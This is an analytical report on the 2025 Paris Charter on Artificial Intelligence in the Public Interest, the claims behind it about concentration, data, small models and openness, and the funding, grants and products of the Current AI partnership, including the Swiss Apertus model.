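# The Paris Charter on AI in the Public Interest and the Current AI Initiative

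## The Paris summit and the text of the charter

The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest is a short political declaration about whom AI should serve and how governments can help it do so. Ten governments endorsed it on 11 February 2025, the last day of the AI Action Summit in Paris. France and India co-chaired the summit, a two-day meeting of heads of state, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It followed international meetings on AI at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives for the Paris meeting: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for a wide range of users, AI that does less damage to the environment, and global governance that is effective and inclusive.

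Before the AI Action Summit began, its organisers wrote in guidelines for side events that they wanted to lay "the foundations for AI in the public interest" by building open infrastructure for the AI sector worldwide. AI safety, which had given the Bletchley meeting its name, was not a separate theme in Paris, and the closest of the five themes was "Trust in AI".

### Three products of one summit

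The document with the most signatures is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the summit statement). The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts 61 signatories in *France's AI Action Summit*. China and India signed. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, as DW (2025) reported, and the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against "excessive regulation" during his visit. One of the statement's six priorities is to help AI innovation thrive while "avoiding market concentration".

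The charter is separate from the summit statement and has far fewer signatories: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. All ten also signed the statement. The United States and China, home to most of the largest AI developers, did not sign the charter, and neither did the United Kingdom. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the statement but not the charter.

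Current AI is a nonprofit partnership of governments, foundations and companies that launched on the same day as the charter with $400 million in commitments. Its launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists nine governments as country partners, all of the charter's ten except India. Computer Weekly reported that nine governments were backing Current AI but named ten, including India.

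Two other documents with similar names are not part of the charter. The same summit produced a Paris declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (November 2026) covers how to evaluate frontier models (the most capable ones) and manage their risks.

### What the charter contains

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. Training and running large models takes compute, meaning chips and the data-centre capacity to house and power them. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, even if the training data and methods stay secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data and methods. Market concentration here means that a few companies control the market for models, data and compute.

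The Élysée, the French president's office, posted the charter on its website on 11 February. *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, from the Sorbonne's AI centre, SCAI, links to that posting. A blog reposted the full English text of *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025) the next day. Two phrases in the repost match wording that MLex, a regulatory news service, quoted on 11 February in *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations* (2025).

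The charter is about 750 words long. The governments begin by stating that AI must be developed, deployed and governed in the public interest. They add that public interest "manifests differently for different communities, countries, and contexts", but that everywhere the public must have opportunities to participate and the outcome must serve equity and equality.

The signatories then write that technology's benefits typically go to the most advantaged people, while its harms all too often land on the most disadvantaged. They reaffirm a commitment to prevent and mitigate harm to individuals and groups, and recognise that nobody should develop and deploy AI in areas where it is incompatible with international human rights law. That last statement names no particular use of AI, although it looks like a ban. States also already have duties under human rights law, whether or not they endorse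 a charter.

The signatories want safeguards as well as "an affirmative vision" of what AI should do for the public. Their vision rests on open public goods and infrastructure, democratic participation, accountability, environmental sustainability and an alternative to "existing market concentration". Open public goods here would be things like shared datasets and free tools, which one group can use without leaving less for others. This is a fairly mild answer to concentration, since the governments propose to build alternatives alongside large AI companies, not to break those companies up or restrict what they may buy.

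The charter then gives two factual claims as reasons for building some things before others. The governments accept that compute is scarce and concentrated, but say that high-quality data is "the main bottleneck". They also say that smaller models can meet specific local needs with much less harm to the environment. The next section considers whether these claims are true, but a fund that accepted both would pay for datasets before data centres. The signatories attach one condition, that new ways of accessing data must comply with privacy and data protection rules.

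In the principles that follow, the governments write that openness today depends largely on "a few actors' decision to partly open their foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. So the companies that release open-weight models could stop. As a remedy, the governments propose a "resilient ecosystem" of standards, tools and best practices to support open models.

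Accountability under the charter covers every step of design, development and deployment. It adds no new rules, relying instead on "the enforcement of existing national and international frameworks", together with research, oversight and a strong civil society. The ten governments can apply their own laws to foreign companies that do business in their markets, but they have little control over what an American or Chinese developer does at home. The charter covers participation and transparency in a single sentence, which describes them as prerequisites for democratic governance but doesn't specify who should participate or what anyone must disclose.

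Last, the governments support "a global initiative for AI in the public interest". It is to provide structured access to datasets, models, compute and independent auditing tools, and to include civil society, affected communities and academics in deliberations about it. The charter does not name Current AI, but the initiative it describes is a close match. Current AI launched that day with nine of the ten endorsers as partners and with data, openness and accountability as its three areas of work. The summit statement does not name Current AI either, but refers to a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator".

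### What the governments promised

In most of the charter, the signatories acknowledge, recognise, agree on principles and support an initiative. A government can do all of that without changing anything at home. The verb "commit" appears twice. The governments commit to uphold the values of public-interest AI set out in the charter, and to encourage a more comprehensive and inclusive design of such AI.

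In the third task, the only one with a deadline, the signatories undertake to identify their contributions and align on shared objectives "in select areas of collaboration" by 30 June 2025. This undertaking sets no minimum contribution and does not oblige anyone to deliver what they identify.

The charter has no budget, enforcement mechanism, reporting duty, secretariat, review meeting or ratification procedure. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, classifies it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement" between executives (*Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*, 2025). That label describes who adopted the charter, and nothing in the wording suggests that the governments meant to create duties a court could enforce. The charter is a political commitment whose force depends on whether ignoring it would be embarrassing.

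Two endorsers made identifiable contributions, both at the summit, months before the deadline. France committed money to Current AI. Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation, in *Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2025), announced that the country would provide high-performance computing services "to the Foundation" in support of the charter's vision. The ministry did not name the foundation, though it most likely meant Current AI, and did not specify the amount of computing time or the duration.

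The evidence from Finland is less encouraging. In April 2025, about ten weeks before the deadline, officials compiled an overview of how Finnish ministries coordinate their work on AI, the Finnish Government's *Tilannekuva tekoälyasioiden koordinaatiosta valtioneuvostossa* (2025). It describes Current AI as a €400 million initiative that France launched and names the foreign ministry as responsible for it, but it lists no Finnish contribution and does not mention the charter. This is weak evidence, because a set of slides could easily leave out a small commitment, but one that officials were actively working on would probably appear in a document like this.

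A non-exhaustive search of public sources found no list of contributions by the ten governments from around 30 June 2025 or later, and no announcement of shared objectives. The governments may have settled the matter privately. The charter does not require them to publish anything, so outsiders cannot tell whether they kept their promise.

### What counts as the public interest

The commitment to uphold the charter's values is only as firm as the charter's idea of public interest. The charter gives conditions for public interest but does not define it, and refers instead to existing definitions and academic research.

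That literature does not supply a fixed test either. *Public interest AI quo vadis*, from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, starts from the political scientist Barry Bozeman's account of the public interest as the outcomes that best serve the long-run survival and well-being of a community regarded as a public. It concludes that nobody can define the public interest universally, and that the people an issue affects have to negotiate it in public, case by case. On this view the charter's vagueness is partly deliberate and partly correct, because a definition handed down by ten governments would exclude the people who ought to be arguing about it.

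The cost is that a government can call almost any existing AI policy an expression of its own context. Something more checkable would help. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which presents a method for auditing AI projects, takes up five criteria from earlier scholarship:

- public justification: a public argument for why the project uses AI, why that serves a public interest, and why it beats the alternatives
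- equity, in the system's purpose and in its design
- deliberation and participatory design, so that the people affected can influence how the project works and who runs it
- technical safeguards, including data quality, accuracy, privacy and security
- openness to validation, meaning that third parties can check whether the system does what its makers intend

The charter includes equity and participation, and it covers much of the last criterion under the name of accountability. The first criterion is nearly absent. The governments want to concentrate on "areas with demonstrated benefits", but they never require anyone to show that AI is a better tool for the job than an alternative such as more staff.

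These criteria help distinguish public-interest AI from three related ideas. "AI for good" usually means applying AI to a worthy problem, such as one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It is defined by its goal, so a company could pick the problem, build the system and judge the results without consulting anyone. In practice, people blur the two ideas. AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* describes three overlapping things called public-interest AI: giving public institutions the means to build their own systems, "AI for good" projects, and attempts to make existing systems less biased. The summit statement also blurs public-interest AI with "AI for good", since its signatories intend to advance the public interest by speeding up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals.

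Open-source AI is about how a developer releases a system. Anyone may use the system, which is a real gain, but they need the right hardware. The opening of *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that an openly available model can remain out of reach for people who lack the data, computing resources and expertise to use it. The position paper *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) goes further and argues that open-source AI, as developers now practise it, will not democratise access by itself. It proposes "public AI", which it compares to roads and libraries. This would add public money for running and adapting models as well as training them, access for people outside the big companies, hosting by institutions that answer to the public, and commitments from private firms.

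Sovereign AI concerns a country's control over the technology it depends on, particularly in relation to foreign suppliers. Finland, which endorsed the charter, has also used this language. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) covers cooperation on frontier models, faster AI adoption through less bureaucracy, stronger commercial ties and better public services. Some of that would serve the public, but a state could achieve full sovereignty by handing everything to one national company with no public say. President Macron mixed the aims of sovereignty and public benefit when Current AI launched, saying that it would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe" and also diversify the market and foster innovation worldwide.

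### Three test cases

A closed model can meet the five criteria, which do not require anyone to publish a model's parameters, though it may seem to conflict with the charter's openness principle. For example, a public hospital might train a model on its own patients' records to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. The hospital can keep the model closed and still explain publicly why it wants the system, test it on different groups of patients, involve patients and staff in the design, and let independent auditors examine it on site. Keeping the model closed may even protect patients, since a model can sometimes reveal pieces of its training data, and the charter makes privacy a precondition for data access. The model stops qualifying if the auditors are never given access, or if a supplier gains a commercial product from the patients' records and the public gets nothing in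 return.

A downloadable model with secret training data has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It does well on access because a university or a small ministry can run it on its own machines, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. Outsiders can test how it behaves, but they cannot check whose data went into it, whether the developer had permission, or which languages and groups the data underrepresents. Nobody outside the company took part in designing it either. The charter's signatories describe this partial openness as too dependent on a few actors. The model is better understood as a component that a public body could still use to build something in the public interest, provided it justified and tested its own application.

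The label "public interest AI" is most tempting for a free public chatbot paid for by a large AI company. Millions of people may benefit, including many who could never afford a subscription, but free access by itself does very little to meet the five criteria. The company chooses what the chatbot does, what happens to users' conversations, and when the free period ends. It may also gain users and data that strengthen its position, adding to the market concentration that the charter's signatories want an alternative to. In *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024), the two professors worry that "public interest AI" could become a marketing label, because the goals of for-profit companies and the public interest do not naturally align.

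The same project could pass, however, if the company only paid for it and a public institution set the rules, opened the system to outside testing and could keep it running if the sponsor left. Corporate money does not disqualify a project, but it makes it necessary to find out what the company gets to decide in return. The same applies to Current AI, whose core partners include Google and Salesforce.

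## The charter's claims about concentration, data, small models and openness

The charter's signatories never set out their reasoning formally, but their case for a fund like Current AI rests on four claims about how AI works and who controls it:

1. A few companies control AI.
2. High-quality data limits anyone building an alternative more than compute does.
3. Smaller models can meet local needs with less compute and less harm to the environment.
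4. Open models depend on a few companies' choices, so they need a supporting ecosystem.

The signatories conclude from these claims that governments should support shared data, open tools and accountability. The case for accountability hardly depends on the claims, since independent audits would be worth having even in a market with many equal competitors. But funding data and open tools ahead of data centres makes sense only if the claims are roughly right, and the charter contains no evidence for them.

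### Who controls AI

Control is tightest in hardware. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describes how few companies AI chips depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the €350 million machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan had 90% of the market for advanced logic chips in 2024. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, dominates AI development and runs only on Nvidia chips, so developers who switch suppliers may have to rewrite a lot of code.

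The consumer chatbot market is also concentrated. ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market in July 2025, according to *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a multinational public AI company. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% of the market in France. These figures are more than a year old, but Tan and colleagues give an explanation that does not depend on the date: the largest companies have an advantage of scale in data, compute, training, distribution and hiring, all at once.

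The case that AI is concentrated is weaker for models themselves. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, an American food delivery company, told congressional investigators it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. A market that offers one company that much choice doesn't look closed. Tan and colleagues themselves accept that language models are becoming a commodity and that the world has enough decent open ones.

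They answer that a free model still needs expensive hardware and engineering before anyone can use it, so market power shifts to the big cloud companies. The commentator Anton Leicht adds that even companies close to the frontier are struggling, and points out in *The Moonshot* that xAI now rents its compute to Anthropic. So the signatories are right about chips, data centres and consumer products, but only partly right about models. This is awkward for them, because they go on to play down compute, where the market is most concentrated.

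### Data or compute

Martin Tisné, France's envoy for public-interest AI at the summit, gave the fullest defence of putting data first. He also ran the AI Collaborative, one of Current AI's founding funders. According to *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025), Tisné argued that much of the data people would want for public purposes, such as helping to cure cancer or analysing government policy, is not on the internet. Governments often hold it already but have not made it easy to use. In other cases, they could create valuable datasets that private companies could not, provided they protected people's privacy.

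Changes in how developers build models partly support this. Sieker and colleagues describe a shift of effort from pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, to post-training, in which developers teach it to hold conversations and do particular tasks. Post-training needs specialist material, dialogues and worked examples, and the web contains little of these. Website owners are also withdrawing permission for AI companies to copy their pages.

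Yet the white paper does not rank data above compute. Public compute is one of its three core recommendations, and data is one of three complementary pathways, alongside compute and models. A project needs chips to produce any results, whereas Sieker and colleagues note that poor data "may not halt AI development", though it makes the results less useful.

*Airbus for AI* puts more emphasis on compute. Tan and colleagues want countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan to merge their national efforts into one company that shares pre-training, compute and expertise, much as European governments once pooled their aircraft industries. They think a $30 million public model, or even a $500 million public data centre, cannot seriously compete with the leading American and Chinese developers. But their first step would require only ten people working for three months with existing open models and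 about $150,000 of computing.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) challenges Tisné most directly, concluding that most of the data used to train frontier models is already public. It estimates that pooled compute could probably produce a frontier model within a few years, but that keeping up would take significantly more investment. The blueprint still includes a role for data, since countries could combine what they hold in particular fields.

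Much of this disagreement is about what people are trying to build. The bottleneck, meaning the input that holds the work back when the others are available, varies from project to project. Suppose a Kenyan broadcaster wants software to transcribe a language with a few hundred thousand speakers. Its engineers could adapt an existing open speech model using a handful of chips for a few days. If only ten hours of transcribed speech exist in the language, a thousand more chips will do almost nothing, while another few hundred hours of recordings could make the software usable. Microsoft has a similar view of what small languages lack. Its Lingua Africa initiative has $5.5 million for collecting data, according to Digital Watch's *How Small AI Solutions Are Creating Big Social Change*.

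The sums are different for a general-purpose model. Engineers commonly estimate the arithmetic needed for training as

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Twice as much text means twice as much computing. Better text can replace worse text at no extra cost, but more text helps only a developer who can afford to train on it.

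General-purpose chatbots also benefit from records of what users liked and disliked, which governments do not have. The researchers behind Apertus, a Swiss public model, have had to look for this data elsewhere. They announced in Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) that Proton, a Swiss technology company, would share feedback that users of its AI assistant volunteer. A company with a popular chatbot can collect such feedback every day, and opening government archives would not close this gap.

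The charter says data is the main bottleneck to "scaling AI models". That is one of the hardest claims to defend about data, because compute may be the tighter limit at the frontier. A better argument for buying data first is that a fund too small to change who owns the world's data centres might still pay for most of the speech recordings that a neglected language needs.

### What small models can and cannot do

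Small models have from millions to a few billion parameters. They use less computing because a conventional model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it produces. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore does about a ninth as much arithmetic per token as one with 70 billion.

Energy use does not follow that ratio exactly, because it also depends on the chips, how many users share them and how long the answers are. A small model that writes nine times as much text to reach the same answer saves no energy. A search found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 comparing small and large models on the same public-service task. The claim of "much less" environmental harm is therefore plausible for a single query, but it rests more on calculation than on measured energy use.

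Newer designs also weaken the link between a model's size and its energy use. In a "mixture of experts" model, only a few specialised parts work on any one question, so a large model can run on the computing power of a much smaller one. A researcher in Orange's *New challenges in AI* warns that developers could use such savings to deploy bigger systems, causing energy use to rebound. The same could happen with small models if people make far more queries because each one uses less energy.

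Some real uses fit the charter's description. The World Bank describes phone-based tools in India that screen for tuberculosis and diabetic conditions without a broadband connection. Speakers at the event that Digital Watch summarised said that small models can come close to human accuracy in targeted tasks, such as helping community health workers make decisions. Both accounts come from supporters of small AI, so they are better evidence that the tools exist than that they work well everywhere.

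Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, argues more generally in AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI* that a single giant model produces worse tools because nobody has defined the task properly. She says engineers normally build a specific tool for a specific setting. She would rather connect many local organisations that curate their own data and train smaller models, including for languages that large companies neglect.

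Small, specialised models have a narrower range of uses than large ones, as Development Gateway notes. The Star's *Why tech firms are aiming for smaller, leaner AI models* (2024) recommended them for simple tasks, such as summarising documents or searching an internal database. A ministry that wanted one system to write software, check a budget and plan a vaccination campaign would probably do better with a large model. Less ambitious uses can have problems too. Speakers at the Digital Watch event reported performance gaps and safety problems in languages with little data, and the signatories had such local settings in mind.

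Leicht argues that a country that wants sovereignty has to compete at the frontier, and that anything less is "sovereignty theatre". This is a fair warning to a government that hopes small models will make it independent of American companies. But it hardly applies to a tuberculosis test, which is useful if it detects the disease, regardless of what the largest models can do.

A more serious difficulty for the charter is that good small models are often made using large ones. Developers remove parts of a large model (pruning), store its numbers less precisely (quantisation), or train a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher" (distillation). Communications of the ACM reports that making the Minitron family of small models this way took up to 40 times fewer training tokens than training each model from scratch. The low cost of a small model therefore depends partly on someone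 else paying for a large one and letting others use it.

The signatories also say that small models need less data, which seems to conflict with the claim that data is the main bottleneck. Both claims can be true if a small model needs less text overall but needs recordings or records that nobody has yet collected.

### Who keeps open models open

Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, sorts current developers by how much they release. Schlag, in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, gives these among other examples:

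| Type of release | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers only | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI |
| Open-weight | The parameters | Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama), Mistral |
| Fully open | The parameters, training data and methods | Allen Institute for AI (OLMo), Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus), AI Singapore (SEA-LION) |

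Google appears twice because it keeps its best models closed and releases the weights of smaller ones. Four of the seven open-weight developers are Chinese, and none of the fully open developers is a large AI company.

The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, and American companies use them widely. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigated the trend with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a report of 20 November, the two Republican chairs found that no American open-weight model competes with the Chinese ones at the price and performance customers want. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the findings, saying that companies choose the Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

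Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS. One version assists in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months.

This is good evidence that openness depends on a few companies' decisions, and those decisions may be changing. The House Homeland Security Committee found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and cited reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. The chairs want the United States to build its own open models, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Users who have already downloaded a model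 can usually keep running it under the old licence, so they are more likely to be stuck with an ageing model than to suddenly lose a working one.

The same facts can count against the charter. Companies released many strong models without help from a public ecosystem, and rivalry between states may produce more. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that members of Congress are advancing a bill to promote American open-source models. A government that wants capable, free models could wait for the two superpowers to supply them, but it would get whatever they chose to release, usually with secret training data, and only for as long as the policy suited them.

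That risk is a better reason for the signatories' worry than for their remedy of standards, tools and best practices. These make an existing model easier to use, but they wouldn't replace Qwen if Alibaba stopped publishing it. Somebody would have to train another large open model, so Sieker and colleagues want governments to ensure that at least one fully open model stays close to the best proprietary ones.

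### Apertus

Switzerland, one of the charter's endorsers, has the best-documented attempt. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus (Latin for "open") with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training both on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. They then used a smaller set of material in 149 languages to train the models to respond to users.

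The team used only openly available data and followed stricter rules than most developers. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to list what automated crawlers should not copy. The team removed pages whose owners had opted out this way by January 2025, even from copies of the web that others had collected earlier. According to Schlag, this removed 8% of their English data and 4% of the rest. They also filtered out personal information and toxic text. During training, they left some tokens out of the calculation that corrects the model's errors, which makes it harder for the model to memorize passages word for word. In tests, this largely prevented verbatim copying, even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

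Apertus has found users, especially where documents are sensitive or multilingual. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, and its migration office benefits most. AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages because its researchers wanted to know exactly what was in the training data. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads in the first year, though downloads are a poor measure of actual use. The project's community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments.

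Apertus is also clearly weaker than its rivals. The original 70-billion-parameter model trails open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, so its size cannot fully explain the gap. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, added image and audio input and improved its reasoning. A company that uses Apertus extensively told Ibrahim that the new version still lags behind other open-weight models on tasks that require a model to carry out several steps by itself. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, had not used Apertus in any client project and found that its answers were less faithful to their sources than those of commercial models. Schlag told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

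Apertus is encouraging for the charter's claim about openness because it shows that public institutions can train a large model and publish everything without relying on a company's generosity. Petersen reports in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that Current AI has since based its own chatbot on the model. Apertus still depends partly on the big developers, though. Schlag explains that the team shaped its behaviour by having a range of strong open-weight models judge its answers against a written charter of values. If companies stopped releasing such models, fully open projects would lose a useful tool.

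The evidence from Apertus on data and compute is more mixed. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that a truly open model has to leave out some data and performs worse as a result, which supports the signatories. But Apertus also had a tiny budget by frontier standards. Training the larger model took 4,096 chips for three months, or about nine million chip-hours. At the $1.50 an hour that Tan and colleagues assume for their own pilot, that would cost around $13 million, not counting staff and test runs. Tan and colleagues put the cost of a leading frontier model at $2 billion, more than a hundred times as much.

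An engineer who works with Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Ibrahim reports that catching up would take new training runs, more computing capacity and more investment, and Apertus already uses a significant share of the public computing available to it. Its community lead acknowledges that this allocation is contested. Giving the Swiss team every dataset it asked for, but no chips, would not resolve that dispute.

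## Current AI's money, backers and projects

Current AI launched with $400 million in commitments. The MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, says the longer-term target is $2.5 billion over five years. The money is for work on data, openness and accountability. Current AI wants to widen access to locally relevant datasets in fields like media, healthcare and education. It also promotes standards and tools that keep AI accessible and adaptable, and supports transparency, auditing and public engagement.

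### Who promised what

In its launch release, Current AI named seven core partners: the French government, two companies (Google and Salesforce) and four philanthropies (the AI Collaborative, the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation). The AI Collaborative is part of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The nine country partners are all of the charter's endorsers except India.

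The release mentions eight governments that committed to "supporting the partnership" but gives no sums, so they did not necessarily promise money. A search found a cash figure only for France, which put in €100 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* (July 2026). Euronews (2025) converted the $400 million to €387 million at the time of the launch, so France's share is about a quarter. The search found no breakdown of the rest, so it is unclear how much Google promised.

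It is also unclear how much of the $400 million Current AI has received. The launch release calls it an investment, Kahn called it an endowment, and The Next Web refers to commitments. An endowment is normally money that an organisation already holds, whereas a commitment can be paid over several years or depend on conditions. A brief search found no accounts and no total for money received or spent. The only spending figure it found is $3.2 million in grants, which excludes salaries and the cost of Current AI's own engineering.

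Fundraising seems to have stalled after the launch. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that commitments "now top $400m", about the same as 17 months earlier. Raising $2.5 billion over five years at a steady pace would have brought in roughly $700 million by then. New organisations rarely raise money steadily, though, and Current AI spent most of its first year without a permanent chief executive.

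Current AI (2025) used Bluesky to announce an interim committee on 13 May 2025, three months after the summit, and advertised for its first chief executive on 16 July. Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026. She had led AI strategy at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and before that founded littleBits, which made snap-together electronic building blocks.

Bdeir's plan is broader than the one Martin Tisné, Current AI's founder, described at the launch. Tisné told Kahn that the new foundation would make grants, many of them for public datasets. In *Open Source Is Mischief*, an interview Graham edited for the nonprofit MIT Solve, Bdeir sets out a strategy of "fund, build, bridge". Current AI still makes grants, but it also develops products with partners and tries to turn scattered projects into a movement. The goal is a complete public-interest "stack", meaning every layer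 from hardware to applications. Bdeir calls the organisation a tech company, a philanthropy and a government body at once, and admits that this makes it complicated to run.

### The offline device

Current AI's first product is a handheld device that answers spoken questions without an internet connection. Its first collaborator was Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, although India is not on the partner list. The two teams built a prototype in about six weeks and demonstrated it in India on 20 February 2026. The Next Web gives the device's name as Suno Sutra.

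Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) includes a transcript of the demonstration. The main application is for people with impaired vision. A user photographs something, presses a button and asks about it in one of 22 or more languages. The device then works through five steps:

1. A speech recognition model turns the question into text.
2. A translation model puts the text into English.
3. A language model answers in English, using the photograph.
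4. The translation model puts the answer into the user's language.
5. A speech model reads it aloud.

Bhashini's engineers fitted all this onto a small machine by quantising the models. Shalindra Pal Singh, a general manager at Bhashini, said this caused no loss of accuracy, but gave no test results. Accuracy matters here because an error in any of the five steps can spoil the answer. If each step were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

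The demonstration is weak evidence. The device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar on a table, but the engineer asked that question in English. He and Singh also asked questions in Hindi, but the transcript does not include the answers. The device is meant to reduce the dominance of English, yet it reasons in English, so anything that translates badly may be lost when questions are translated into English or answers are translated back.

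Still, offline processing is a sensible idea because it suits places with poor connections and keeps users' questions off company servers. Current AI has released the design so that others can build on it, and Bhashini put up $110,000 for a challenge to developers who do. The prototype runs on Nvidia's Jetson platform, so even this alternative uses a chip from the dominant supplier. Andrew Tergis, the lead engineer, said the software could run on other hardware.

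### The first grants

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, about 16 months after the launch. The Next Web reports that $3.2 million went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous Amazonian data inside the territory, and tools for auditing AI systems.

The African-language grantee is apparently the Masakhane African Languages Hub, and the Lebanese one the Institute for Worldmaking. The institute is a research lab that helps artists and scholars imagine futures for the Arab world, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Institute for Worldmaking (IWM)*. It also keeps a searchable database of how major institutions acquire, describe or leave out futurist work by Arab artists. The search found no amounts for individual grantees. According to Granted AI, a grants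 directory and not a very strong source, Current AI does not publish individual grant sizes, eligibility criteria or deadlines.

To explain Current AI's interest in culture, Bdeir describes asking an image generator to picture an iftar, the meal that ends a day of fasting in Ramadan, for a flyer. The image showed orange hummus, tiny portions and no water. She blames training images that reflect how outsiders have pictured the Arab world. Current AI later set up a grant programme called Culture Preservation to support AI that records and enriches cultures without oversimplifying them.

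These grants raise a problem that the charter's signatories passed over. The signatories wanted open public goods, but a dataset that never leaves an Amazonian territory is not open to everyone. Bdeir has a good reason for accepting this limit. She told The Next Web that companies have trained models on missionary Bible translations in some Indigenous languages without first getting the speakers' consent. A community with that experience may reasonably prefer control to openness. She also concedes that no grantee has fully settled who owns the data.

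Two of Current AI's funders have moved faster. Humanity AI, a pooled fund that includes the Ford Foundation, made its first grants, worth more than $18 million, in May 2026, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has announced $75.8 million of spending across 149 grants for AI with a public purpose, nearly 24 times Current AI's first round. Both foundations could have given more money directly to projects like these. Sending it through Current AI makes sense only if governments, companies and foundations can do something together that they couldn't do separately, and its four grants are too few to show that.

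### A map of open-source AI

At the start of July 2026, Current AI published the Open Source AI Gap Map, an index of existing open datasets, models and tools. In his blog post *Open Source AI Gap Map* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison was more excited about the data behind the map than the map itself. Current AI released that data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

The first version covers 421 products from 228 organisations in detail: 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. About 24,400 more items are on a list that nobody has yet sorted or scored, so the detailed part covers less than 2% of the total.

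Datasets make up only 12% of the map's detailed entries, but this is weak evidence for the charter's claim that data is the main bottleneck. The map's makers chose which products to research first, and the count treats a dataset of a thousand recordings the same as one with trillions of words. The map is more useful for avoiding grants for things that already exist. It could also become a public test of Current AI's judgement, if later grants go to the gaps Current AI has identified.

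### Alpha Chat

The most ambitious project is AI Potluck, named after a meal to which every guest brings a dish. Current AI has given itself 12 months to assemble an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components. In July 2026 it launched the first result, an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat, in Geneva. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built the chatbot in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as a model, safety tools or computing power.

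The chatbot runs on Apertus, the fully open Swiss model. Petersen reports that Current AI picked it after an independent evaluation of the available open-weight models on four criteria: the provenance of the training data, openness, governance and ability in many languages. Leaving out general ability makes sense for a project about trustworthy foundations, but it means that the choice is little evidence of how good the answers are. On the Apertus website, its developer, the Swiss AI Initiative, calls the model competitive with top open models of its size, but outside assessments are less favourable.

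The design is unlike that of most commercial chatbots:

- Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or try to keep users talking.
- It shows how much time and energy a user has spent.
- One click deletes all of a user's data.
- A transparent view shows which tools the system is using during a conversation.

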